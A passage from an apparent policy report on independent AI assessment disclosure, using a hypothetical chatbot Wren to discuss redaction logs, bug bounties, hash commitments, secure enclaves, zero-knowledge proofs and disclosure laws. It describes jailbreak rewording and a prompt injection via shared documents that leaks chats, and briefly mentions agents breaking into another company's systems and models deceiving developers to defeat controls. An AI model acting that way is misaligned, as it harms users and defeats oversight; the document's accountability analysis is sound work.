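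1. **Calder makes a request.** It marks the exact words it wants removed, gives a reason from an agreed list and explains what would go wrong if they appeared. Northgate can propose redactions too.
2. **Northgate decides within five working days.** It can accept, refuse or write a paraphrase. It enters the decision in a log, along with the date or event that will end the redaction.
3. **Either side can object, and so can some other readers.** Calder can contest a refusal. A regulator or a second outside assessor with the full report can object that Northgate removed too much.
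4. **An arbitrator settles the dispute within ten working days.** The two sides choose this person before anyone knows the findings, and pay the same fee whatever the decision.
5. **The redaction lapses.** Northgate then publishes the words, unless the arbitrator agrees to a renewal for a new period.

Brundage and colleagues recommend arbitration for disagreements over redaction, at least until a standard-setting body exists to handle them. They also say the process should not significantly delay the audit. Northgate could therefore publish on schedule without the disputed words and mark the gap as disputed. Similarly, while the SEC reviews a contested inspection report, the PCAOB must issue a redacted version unless the SEC orders otherwise.

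The agreed reasons for withholding information could be exploit details, dangerous knowledge, personal data, trade secrets and any grounds the law requires. "Security" is too broad to be a useful reason. The risk categories from Hurel and colleagues are more precise, but some concern how an assessor manages its access, such as accounts that stay open too long, and would rarely justify removing text from a report.

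For the first assessment of Wren, the log might contain these entries:

| Passage | Calder's reason | Decision | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the fraud trick | Exploit detail: anyone could copy it | Withhold | When a larger retest confirms the fix; otherwise a new decision on 31 May 2027 |
| Number of suspicious messages that triggers a review | Exploit detail: attackers could stop one short | Withhold | Never automatically; Northgate reviews it every year |
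| Names of the two staff interviewed | Personal data | Withhold | Never |
| 87% of complaints reviewed on time | Trade secret | Refuse | Does not apply |

The public version of the log would leave out the passages and any part of the reasons that would reveal them. Readers could still tell whether most of the missing material concerns attacks or Calder's business.

### When "security" means embarrassment

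If Calder cared more about its next round of funding than about fraudsters, it could still describe almost every unwelcome fact as a security risk. Withholding details by audience and withholding them by time each need their own rule.

| What Calder might try | What prevents it |
|---|---|
| Call the 87% figure a security risk | Calder must give a reason category and explain how an attacker would use the figure |
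| Have a whole finding removed | The summary gives the number of findings withheld in full |
| Admit to a finding but hide how bad it is | Severity is always public |
| Persuade Northgate to drop a finding from the draft | The summary gives the number of findings in the first draft and in the final version |
| Remove a page to hide one sentence | Northgate removes the fewest words that will do |
| Announce a fix that doesn't work | Only a successful retest counts as a fix |
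| Ask for one extension after another | The redaction lapses unless the arbitrator renews it |

The reason category matters most, because it forces Calder to make a claim that someone can check. Calder would struggle to explain how a fraudster could use the fact that staff reviewed 39 complaints late. It could more easily claim "trade secret", since almost any fact about a company might interest a rival. The category would then show readers that the motive was commercial, but not whether that was a good enough reason to withhold the detail.

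Counts can also mislead, because Calder might persuade Northgate to merge five withheld findings into one. Northgate should therefore decide how to divide the findings before it hears Calder's objections. Publishing a withheld finding's severity also has some risk, because attackers who read "one critical finding withheld" learn that a search could succeed. But attackers already know that most chatbots have weaknesses, and without the severity, customers wouldn't know whether this chatbot's weaknesses are bad enough for them to stop using it.

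### Flaws that outsiders report

People who have no contract with the developer find many weaknesses. In 2023, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it print pieces of its training data, including personal information. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November. They chose the 90-day deadline themselves, by analogy with how software flaws are disclosed.

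Longpre and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that such reports shouldn't depend on the researcher's judgement and contacts. Researchers often tell one developer about a flaw that affects several, and some keep quiet because they fear a lawsuit or the loss of their account. They propose a standard report form with the system version, the steps to reproduce the flaw and who could be harmed. Developers would run programmes that accept reports on a wide range of flaws, with legal protection for researchers who follow the rules. A coordination centre would pass each report to every developer and customer it might affect.

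The centre's large collection of working attacks would make it a tempting target, so it should delete or lock away their exact wording once the affected developers have it. It could also be flooded with bad reports, and a standard form helps only if someone can check what people put in it. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty (a scheme that pays for reports of flaws) after false reports written with AI had used up much of their time.

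Developers' own programmes have been narrower than this proposal. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in April 2023, it excluded ways of getting its models to say forbidden things. It later paid for some of these under stricter terms. In July 2025, it offered $25,000 for a single prompt that could get ChatGPT's agent to answer ten dangerous questions about biology. It chose the participants and required them to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic has run similar bounties by invitation. Secrecy about biological weapons is easy to defend, but researchers who have signed such an agreement can't threaten to publish if the company is slow to act.

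The companies have separate policies for flaws that their models find in other people's software. In June 2025, OpenAI said it would leave the timing of publication open by default. In April 2026, Anthropic set a limit of 90 days plus a further 45 on withholding details of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Outsiders could reasonably ask for a similar limit for flaws in Claude itself, at least those that Anthropic can fix by changing a filter.

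### Six months with one finding

Suppose the bank now uses Wren, and Northgate tests it again. On 12 January 2027, Northgate discovers that instructions hidden in a shared document can make Wren show one business customer's chats to another. The attack works in 34 of 50 attempts, and Northgate rates the finding serious. Calder has 90 days to fix the flaw, until 12 April.

The table shows what each audience learns on each date. The regulator gets a lightly redacted report, and the bank has signed a confidentiality agreement.

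| Date | Calder's board | Regulator | The bank | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Everything, including the hidden instructions and the cause | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 19 January | Nothing new | The cause and the affected feature | Shared documents can leak chats, so switch them off | A serious privacy finding exists; the deadline is 12 April |
| 15 February | The arbitrator's decision | The arbitrator's decision and the redaction log | 34 of 50 attempts worked | 34 of 50 attempts worked; two details withheld as exploit detail |
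| 10 March | The first fix failed in 6 of 100 attempts | The same | The same | The same |
| 12 April | An extension to 26 April | The same | The same | The same |
| 23 April | The second fix stopped all 300 attempts | The same | The same, so shared documents can go back on | The same |
| 24 May | Nothing new | Nothing new | The cause | The cause |
| 12 July | Nothing new | The hidden instructions | The hidden instructions | The hidden instructions |

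Calder asked for three redactions in early February. Northgate agreed to withhold the hidden instructions and the cause, which was that Wren stored different customers' chats in the same place. It refused to withhold the figure of 34 out of 50. Calder said this was also exploit detail but couldn't explain how an attacker would use it, so the arbitrator ruled that Northgate should publish it.

Only a retest stops the countdown to disclosure, because a fix may not fully work. After Calder's first fix, 6% of attacks still worked. Calder could have announced on 8 March that it had "addressed" the problem, and the bank might have switched shared documents back on. Calder got its extension because it had a second fix ready to install on 20 April. If that had also failed, Northgate would have published the cause on 26 April and advised every customer to stop sharing documents. It would have kept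 the instructions private, because anyone could have used them straight away.

The instructions stayed private until July because they also worked on a chatbot made by one of Calder's rivals, which didn't finish its fix until late June. Northgate had discovered this in January when it tried the instructions on other chatbots. On 19 January it sent the rival the exact wording, which the rival needed to test its own product. Publishing the cause in May didn't harm the rival, because the way Calder stored chats had nothing to do with the rival's system.

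Ordinary users fared worst under this arrangement. The bank could protect itself from 19 January, but a person chatting with Wren on another company's website knew only that Wren had a serious privacy problem, and had no setting to change. Northgate could have reduced the risk to these users by pressing Calder to switch off shared documents for everyone until the fix passed its retest. Researchers could not try the attack until 12 July, and by then they could test only the repaired version of Wren.

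## Checking a summary without seeing the full report

Calder wants a shorter account of Northgate's first assessment for its own website, and writes this:

> Independent testers found that Wren refuses 99% of plain requests for help with fraud. A single rewording method caused most of the failures they saw. We have since changed our filters, and Wren refused 96 of 100 new requests that used this method.

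Every sentence is true, but customers who read only this summary would not guess that Wren answered 59 of 200 disguised requests, or that Calder's staff reviewed 13% of complaints late. Checking each sentence against the full report would not reveal that Calder left these results out.

### Four checks by people

The simplest check is an attestation. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could publish a summary together with the auditor's attestation that it is fair. "Fair" is vague, so Northgate could instead attest that the summary mentions every finding Northgate rated serious and that no omitted finding would change the overall conclusion. Northgate could not sign that attestation for Calder's page. Brundage and colleagues also cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors have to sign their findings. Still, readers have only the word of one assessor,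 and Calder may be paying that assessor.

Calder might also publish its page without asking Northgate. Northgate therefore needs a contractual right to disagree in public, even if it can say only that "this page omits a serious finding". Financial auditors have to modify the opinion that appears with a company's accounts if they disagree with the accounts or can't get enough evidence to judge them. But an assessor hoping for another invitation may not use its right to disagree. Silence from Northgate would reassure readers only if they knew that Northgate had this right and had used it before.

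A second assessor that repeats part of the work doesn't have to rely on Northgate's honesty. It could rerun Northgate's test items, which would reveal mistakes in running or grading the test, or write new ones, which would show whether the result depended on Northgate's choice of items. Either way, it needs lasting access to the tested version of Wren. Charnock and colleagues consider such access important for independent replication.

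If the second assessor got a different score, that would not prove Northgate was wrong. Wren refused 70.5% of Northgate's 200 disguised requests. If it refused only 60 of 100 new ones, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in fourteen. Differences in method can also change the score. When several governments' institutes tested AI agents together, AISI noted that earlier joint exercises had shown that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". The second assessor should record every difference in method before comparing scores.

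Repeating a test also won't reveal what a summary omits unless the second assessor sees the full report. With the full report, the assessor could write its own summary before reading the published one. If its summary opened with the 59 failures and Calder's page didn't mention them, the omission would be obvious.

An inspector with the power to demand any full report could make the same comparison across all of an assessor's work. If 4 of Northgate's 40 summaries were misleading, an inspector who read 10 of the full reports at random would have a 70% chance of catching at least one. Until AI has such an inspector, Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund watchdogs that would check published claims at least quarterly. The watchdogs could measure how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, but they couldn't compel anyone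 to hand over a full report.

### Fixing the report in place with a hash

Even an inspector could be misled if Northgate rewrote the full report before handing it over. A cryptographic commitment makes such a change detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, typically 64 characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string.

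1. Northgate finishes the full report and generates a long random number, which it keeps secret.
2. It joins the two, hashes the result and prints the hash in the published summary.
3. Months later, it gives the report and the random number to an inspector or a court.
4. The recipient hashes them again. If the string matches the published one, the report hasn't changed since the summary came out.

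Without the random number, someone could use the hash to work out redacted details. Suppose a customer has a copy of the report in which Northgate has blacked out only one number, the count of suspicious messages that triggers a review. The customer could fill in 1, hash the report, compare the result with the published string, and then try 2, 3 and so on. A laptop could test the first thousand guesses almost immediately. If Northgate adds a random 256-bit number, the customer would also have to guess that number, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

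Hashing the whole report at once means that Northgate has to reveal all of it or none of it. To reveal one finding at a time, it can hash the findings separately and combine the hashes in a tree. With four findings, each with its own random number:

- A, B, C and D are the hashes of findings 1 to 4.
- E is the hash of A and B together, and F is the hash of C and D together.
- The root is the hash of E and F together, and Northgate publishes only this.

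When the redaction on finding 3 lapses, Northgate publishes the finding, its random number, D and E. Readers calculate C from the finding and its random number, F from C and D, and the root from E and F. If the root matches, finding 3 appeared word for word in the original report. Readers learn nothing about the other three findings. Revealing one finding from a report of a thousand would take only ten extra hashes. Each finding needs its own random number because D would otherwise let readers test guesses about finding 4. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) uses a similar tree to commit to the intermediate steps of a language model's calculations, with a separate random value for each piece.

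Northgate found a privacy flaw in January 2027 but published the cause only in May, after Calder's fix. A tree commitment from January would have shown that nobody had softened the description in between.

The commitment proves only that nobody altered the text. Northgate could commit to a false report, or leave out a finding before hashing. It could also commit to a harsh version and a mild one and later reveal whichever suited it, so it should publish one root per assessment, along with the number of findings. Because Northgate could refuse to reveal anything, someone else, such as the arbitrator, should hold a sealed copy of the report.

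### Running the test in a sealed computer

A commitment can't show that Northgate really ran the tests in its report. For counts like Wren's refusals, a secure enclave can provide much of that evidence. An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. It also keeps hidden test items out of the developer's logs. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how two parties can use one:

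1. One party rents the machine and starts it with software that both can inspect.
2. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads, then signs the hashes with a key based on secrets that the manufacturer built into it. (Engineers also call this signed record an attestation, though no person vouches for anything.)
3. Each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects.
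4. The developer sends its weights and the assessor sends its test items, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
5. Both approve the code that will run. The enclave runs it, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

The assessor never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the items or the replies. The signed record shows what software was running, so a false result would require a flaw in that software or a breach of the hardware. Step 5 is difficult because the developer's code for running the model may also be secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting a party black out parts of its code if software can confirm that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.

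The first trial with an AI company used stand-ins. In 2024, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues tested GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's private models and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the UK institute's secret one (*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*). The process took 28 minutes. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says this trial missed the main goal because neither side had a real secret to protect.

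Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, added a public log that links the hash of a model to the hash of the test and the result. Customers' later conversations also run in an enclave, which starts only if the model's hash matches the one in the log. A bank could then confirm that it was using the version of Wren that Northgate had tested. Their prototype ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary processors. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip (GPU). They expect enclaves on GPUs to be far cheaper.

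*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a trial in which both sides had real secrets. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI tested it with AILuminate items that no model had processed before, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private set. The trial ran in an enclave on a single GPU, and this kind of enclave slows computation by less than 5%.

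The trial falls short of the full design, as Trask, Messing and colleagues disclose. Google could not rebuild the model from open code in time, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google's services also signed and verified the record of what software was running. Enclaves are supposed to protect users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude, but here the cloud provider was also the company under test. A later trial on another company's cloud would be more convincing.

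Enclaves also depend on the chip's manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues point out that running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers would make the result harder to fake, but breaking any one enclave could leak the secrets.

### Proving a result with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a secret model produced a particular answer without revealing the model or asking the verifier to trust a chip. The developer turns the calculation into a huge set of polynomial equations, and the verifier checks them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000, for example, can agree at no more than 1,000 points, so if the verifier picks from 2¹²⁴ possible points, a cheating developer has almost no chance of passing.

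South, Camuto and colleagues applied this to test results in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that is quick to check. The developer publishes a hash of its weights, runs the model on a public set of test items and attaches a proof to each answer. A further proof can combine these so that the public sees only the score. Customers can later challenge the developer to prove that a suspicious answer came from the same weights.

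The method was hopelessly slow for large models. One proof for a language model with 250,000 parameters took 46 minutes and covered one token, so proving a 100-token reply one token at a time would have taken more than three days. Since then the cost has fallen enormously:

| System | Parameters | Hides the weights? | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT test (South and colleagues, 2024) | 250,000 | Yes | 46 minutes per token |
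| zkLLM (2024), on Llama 2 | 7 billion | Yes | 388 seconds per inference |
| Sable (November 2026), on Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | No | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve (November 2026), on Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion | Yes | 71 to 93 times as long as a normal server takes to process the same prompt |

The zkLLM figure comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which proposes a much faster alternative. The server commits to all the model's intermediate values in a hash tree and then reveals only some of them. This takes milliseconds but does not provide a purely cryptographic guarantee.

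In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. At that price, proofs for 400 test items of that length would cost about $26 and take one GPU just over ten hours. Sable suits models whose weights are already public, because about 19,000 proofs would reveal secret weights. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token, and checking a whole reply requires a looser standard.

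Both systems prove how a modified version of the model behaves. This version uses whole-number arithmetic because rounding in the original can vary from run to run. Solberg's version picks the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. A safety score for the modified version is therefore not quite a score for the model that customers use, unless the developer serves them the modified version.

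Song avoids this by checking random samples of the real calculation, allowing a margin for rounding. His largest complete test so far used much smaller models. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass.

A more basic drawback of zero-knowledge proofs for assessors is that the developer sees every test item, because it has to run the model to make the proof. The proof can hide the items from the public, but only an enclave also hides them from the developer.

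### What would work on a frontier model now

Attestations, public disagreement, repeat tests and hash commitments work for a model of any size. Northgate could add a hash commitment to its next summary in an afternoon, using free software.

Enclaves are ready for models that fit on one GPU, as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite does. The largest models need many GPUs, and Trask, Messing and colleagues leave that case for future work. In its 2024 trial, OpenMined also identified a new risk at that scale, which is that the timing of messages between the chips could reveal how a model works. Zero-knowledge proofs now work for models as large as some frontier models, but not yet for the systems that developers deploy.

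Neither technology would have fixed Calder's page. An enclave could have confirmed that Wren refused 99% of plain requests, and Calder could then have advertised the figure as cryptographically verified. A customer could still learn about the 59 failures only from someone who had read the full report and was free to talk about it.

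## What rules require to be published and allow to be withheld

The main disclosure rules of December 2026 would not make Calder publish the 59 failures, though a law could. The rules apply to the largest AI developers, big online platforms and employers, and even the companies they cover can withhold a good deal.

The table compares five of these rules. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws on frontier AI. The EU code is the safety and security chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms in the EU, and New York City's Local Law 144 covers software for hiring and promotion.

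| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code | DSA | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must be assessed** | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations to train; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as SB 53 | Signatories with the most advanced models | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Employers and agencies that use automated tools to screen people |
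| **By whom** | The developer itself | The developer itself | The developer and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | An independent auditor, every year | An independent auditor, every year |
| **Against what** | The developer's own framework | The developer's own framework | A framework that the developer writes to the code's requirements | The duties in the DSA | Selection rates by sex and race, with no pass mark |
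| **What is published** | The framework; summaries of risk assessments, their results and outsiders' involvement | Same as SB 53 | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The audit report, the risk assessment and the company's response | A summary of the results |
| **Grounds for redaction** | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same as SB 53 | Protecting safeguards; sensitive commercial information | Confidential information, security of the service, public security, harm to users | None listed |
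| **Must redactions be explained?** | Yes, in the published version | Yes, in the published version | No | Only to regulators | Does not apply |
| **Who sees the full text** | The developer, which must keep it for five years | Same as SB 53 | The EU's AI Office | The European Commission and a national regulator | The employer and its auditor |

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a law firm's note, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The two laws are now nearly the same. Long passages of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, match AGORA's archived copy of the Californian text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), word for word.

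Both require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. With each new model, large developers must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

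A developer can satisfy that last requirement by reporting that no third party was involved. Its framework must describe its approach to outside assessment, and New York requires that description to be "in detail", but neither law sets a minimum amount of outside assessment.

The redaction clauses require more than most voluntary practice does. A developer may remove only what is "necessary" to protect one of the listed interests. It must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, so readers should be able to tell whether the developer was protecting a trade secret or avoiding a security risk.

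But the laws require only summaries of the assessments. A developer that leaves an awkward result out of a summary hasn't redacted anything, so it doesn't have to explain the omission. The main protection is a ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. "Misleading" could cover a page like Calder's, on which every sentence is true. But someone would still have to find out what the page left out, and the redaction clauses don't automatically give any regulator the right to see the full text.

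The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor first signed in December 2025 was much stronger than the final law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), it would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's summary report with appropriate redactions. Developers would also have had to make unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division.

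The governor then negotiated an amendment, which she signed in March 2026. The final version does not require a third-party audit, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For the smallest company that the law counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

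In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) preferred New York's bill to SB 53 because New York's would have stopped companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. The amendment, S. 8828, replaced that bill with disclosure duties, so ARI's main objection to SB 53 now applies to New York too.

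Some of the most useful information goes only to the state. Large developers must send officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both kinds of report are exempt from public-records requests. The public gets an annual report of anonymised, combined incident information, starting in January 2027 in California and a year later in New York.

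The definition of a critical incident is also narrow. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing. An incident that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage counts only if the model deceives its developer to defeat its controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Behaviour that a test was designed to provoke doesn't count. Neither law would necessarily require a developer to report a serious break-in.

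The Illinois law that Bramwell describes requires an audit of AI developers, but nobody has settled who is qualified to carry it out. The federal government has kept even its criteria for reviewing frontier systems secret, so outsiders can't hold developers or the government to them. In a September 2026 letter to the president, a coalition that included ARI (2026) asked the government to publish its voluntary framework for these reviews, which supports an executive order from June.

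### The EU code

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) takes nearly the opposite approach to California's. Under it, the regulator sees almost everything but the public may see very little.

A developer that signs the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice has to give the AI Office a full report on each new model by the time it goes on the market. Only national security law can justify redactions in that copy. The developer has to publish a summary of the report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it makes the first judgement about whether it is. It can leave out sensitive commercial information, and anything that would weaken its safeguards, without telling readers why. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The code only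 recommends publishing other model documentation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The code asks for outside evaluation, but a signatory can skip it if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Evaluators control the publication of their own findings, subject to any confidentiality agreement, which is an advantage over a contract that lets the developer block publication.

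The code calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't say what access each of these involves. On their reading, the three terms correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. If they are right, one signatory could let evaluators only send messages to its model, another could let them inspect the weights, and both could claim to have complied.

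### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 requires an outside assessment but no publication. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing from outside.
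4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

An auditor's findings therefore go to the board committee and need not go further. The signatories declared that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but the Accord gives the public no findings on which to base that confidence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it also creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

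On 3 December, the White House announced the first deadlines. By 31 December, each of the six companies is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and, Stan reports, announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

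Oddly, these dates require each company to hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards that the auditor will presumably apply. The company could therefore write those standards after hearing what the auditor is likely to find, which fixing a rubric in advance is meant to prevent.

The Accord does not address publication, and the state laws do little to make up for that. If an auditor under the Accord also examined a new model's catastrophic risks, the developer would have to disclose the extent of the auditor's involvement. The public might learn of a very critical audit only from one sentence saying that it took place. The companies are free to publish more, and the auditors they hire this month could require this in their contracts.

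### What developers promise

For most developers, how much outsiders can see still depends on what the developers promise in their own policies. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July and has separate sections on redactions, choosing external reviewers, reviewers' access and what a review should contain.

Much of this dates from version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced in February as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. That version introduced regular risk reports, which Anthropic publishes with redactions. In some circumstances, outside experts must review an unredacted or lightly redacted copy of a report and give their verdict publicly.

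In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, the power to request such a review and approve the reviewers. This weakens Anthropic's control over who assesses it, but Anthropic still selects the reviewers for the Trust to approve, so it can leave out its toughest critics.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account of itself. The value of an outside review also depends on terms the policy leaves to each contract, such as whether Anthropic can veto publication.

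Other developers have promised less. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 provides for outside testing if the company decides that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. The company may summarise or redact what it publishes to protect safety or its intellectual property. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 says the company aims to inform governments if a model reaches a danger threshold and poses a serious risk that the company hasn't reduced. The framework makes no similar promise to inform the public.

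The state laws have made such promises riskier to give. Both laws require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and New York can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation. A company can therefore be penalised for skipping an outside review if it promised one for every model, but it is almost impossible to show that it broke a promise to "consider" outside reviews, so its lawyers will prefer the vaguer wording. SaferAI's ratings create the opposite incentive, because they give more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". In response to Anthropic's update, GovAI says it would rather companies were honest about their limits than left promises in place that they won't fulfil, but it worries that competitors will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

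### How employers responded in New York City

New York City's hiring law, enforced since July 2023, has a longer record than any of the rules for frontier AI, but that record is poor.

An auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group of applicants by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most successful group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing it. But that would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue under other laws, so employers with bad results have a strong reason not to publish.

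For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices telling applicants about the tools from 13 (3.3%).

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only to a tool that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. The 18 reports would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers had used such a tool, but only 9% if 200 had. The researchers called this "null compliance", because a missing report could mean that the employer is breaking the law or that the law doesn't apply to it.

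Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Hiring tools in New York may be fair, or employers with worse results may have dropped the tool or decided that the law didn't cover them. A reader who averaged the published ratios couldn't tell these explanations apart.

The city did little to check whether companies complied with the law. According to *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller's office, the city's consumer protection department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about these tools, three quarters did not reach the right place. The department also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

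Relying on complaints was never likely to work, because applicants who get no notice don't know that software rejected them. The fines are also small, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a persistent offender could owe more than $500,000 a year, but only if someone detected the violations.

The state laws on frontier AI have a milder version of the same problem. Outsiders can usually estimate whether a company's revenue exceeds $500 million, but only the developer knows exactly how much computing power it used to train a model. If it releases a model without a transparency report, outsiders can't tell whether it broke the law or trained the model with fewer than the 10²⁶ operations that would bring it under the law. More efficient training would also put very capable models outside the law. California's legislators seem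 to have foreseen these problems. In AGORA's text of the law, the state's technology department must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

### The first audits under the Digital Services Act

The DSA is much harder to avoid because the European Commission formally designates each platform the law covers. Facebook, for example, can't decide for itself that it is exempt. The platform pays for the audit, and the auditor rates its compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments or negative.

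One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform cannot offset a serious failure with good results elsewhere, as it could under many AI rubrics. But filing a form late and failing to protect children can lead to the same overall opinion. Readers need the details to tell such cases apart, and the platform may redact those details.

A platform has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations and must justify rejecting any of them. It must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. If it removes anything from the public version, it must send the complete report to the regulators with its reasons. The public version doesn't have to include those reasons, so readers can't tell whether the platform removed a passage to conceal a security flaw or to avoid embarrassment.

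The EU's Digital Services Act lets platforms publish their risk assessments together with the audit. The first platforms had to assess their risks by late August 2023, so the public saw those assessments only in November 2024, about 15 months later. An assessment that old would be of little use for a chatbot that changes every few weeks.

In *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025), the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of campaigning and research organisations, complained that the published risk assessments listed many safety measures but gave little of the data readers would need to judge whether the measures worked. The group's members generally want stricter enforcement, but the complaint is plausible because the law prescribes few specific numbers. Rules on redaction can't help where a company never wrote the data down.

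The Commission has also acted without waiting for auditors. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, partly for misleading users with its blue checkmarks. The published audits can't have prompted the case, because the Commission opened it in December 2023, eleven months before the first audit reports came out.

### Should publication be mandatory?

In SB 53, California's legislature justified mandatory publication by finding that, although large developers had started publishing frameworks voluntarily, not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. New York's legislature repeated the finding almost word for word. A rule matters most for the companies with the most to hide, because they are the least likely to publish voluntarily.

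Desai wants every assurance report to state its scope, limitations and material findings. Otherwise, she argues, customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. But she has in mind reports for boards, regulators and customers, and a company could satisfy all three with a confidential report.

New York City's experience is an argument for including the public. The comptroller's staff could check the city's work on those 32 companies because the law required the documents to be public. Anyone with a web browser could have done much the same, as Wright's students did. But nobody outside the EU's AI Office can check its reading of a full model report, so if the office misses something, the mistake will probably stay hidden.

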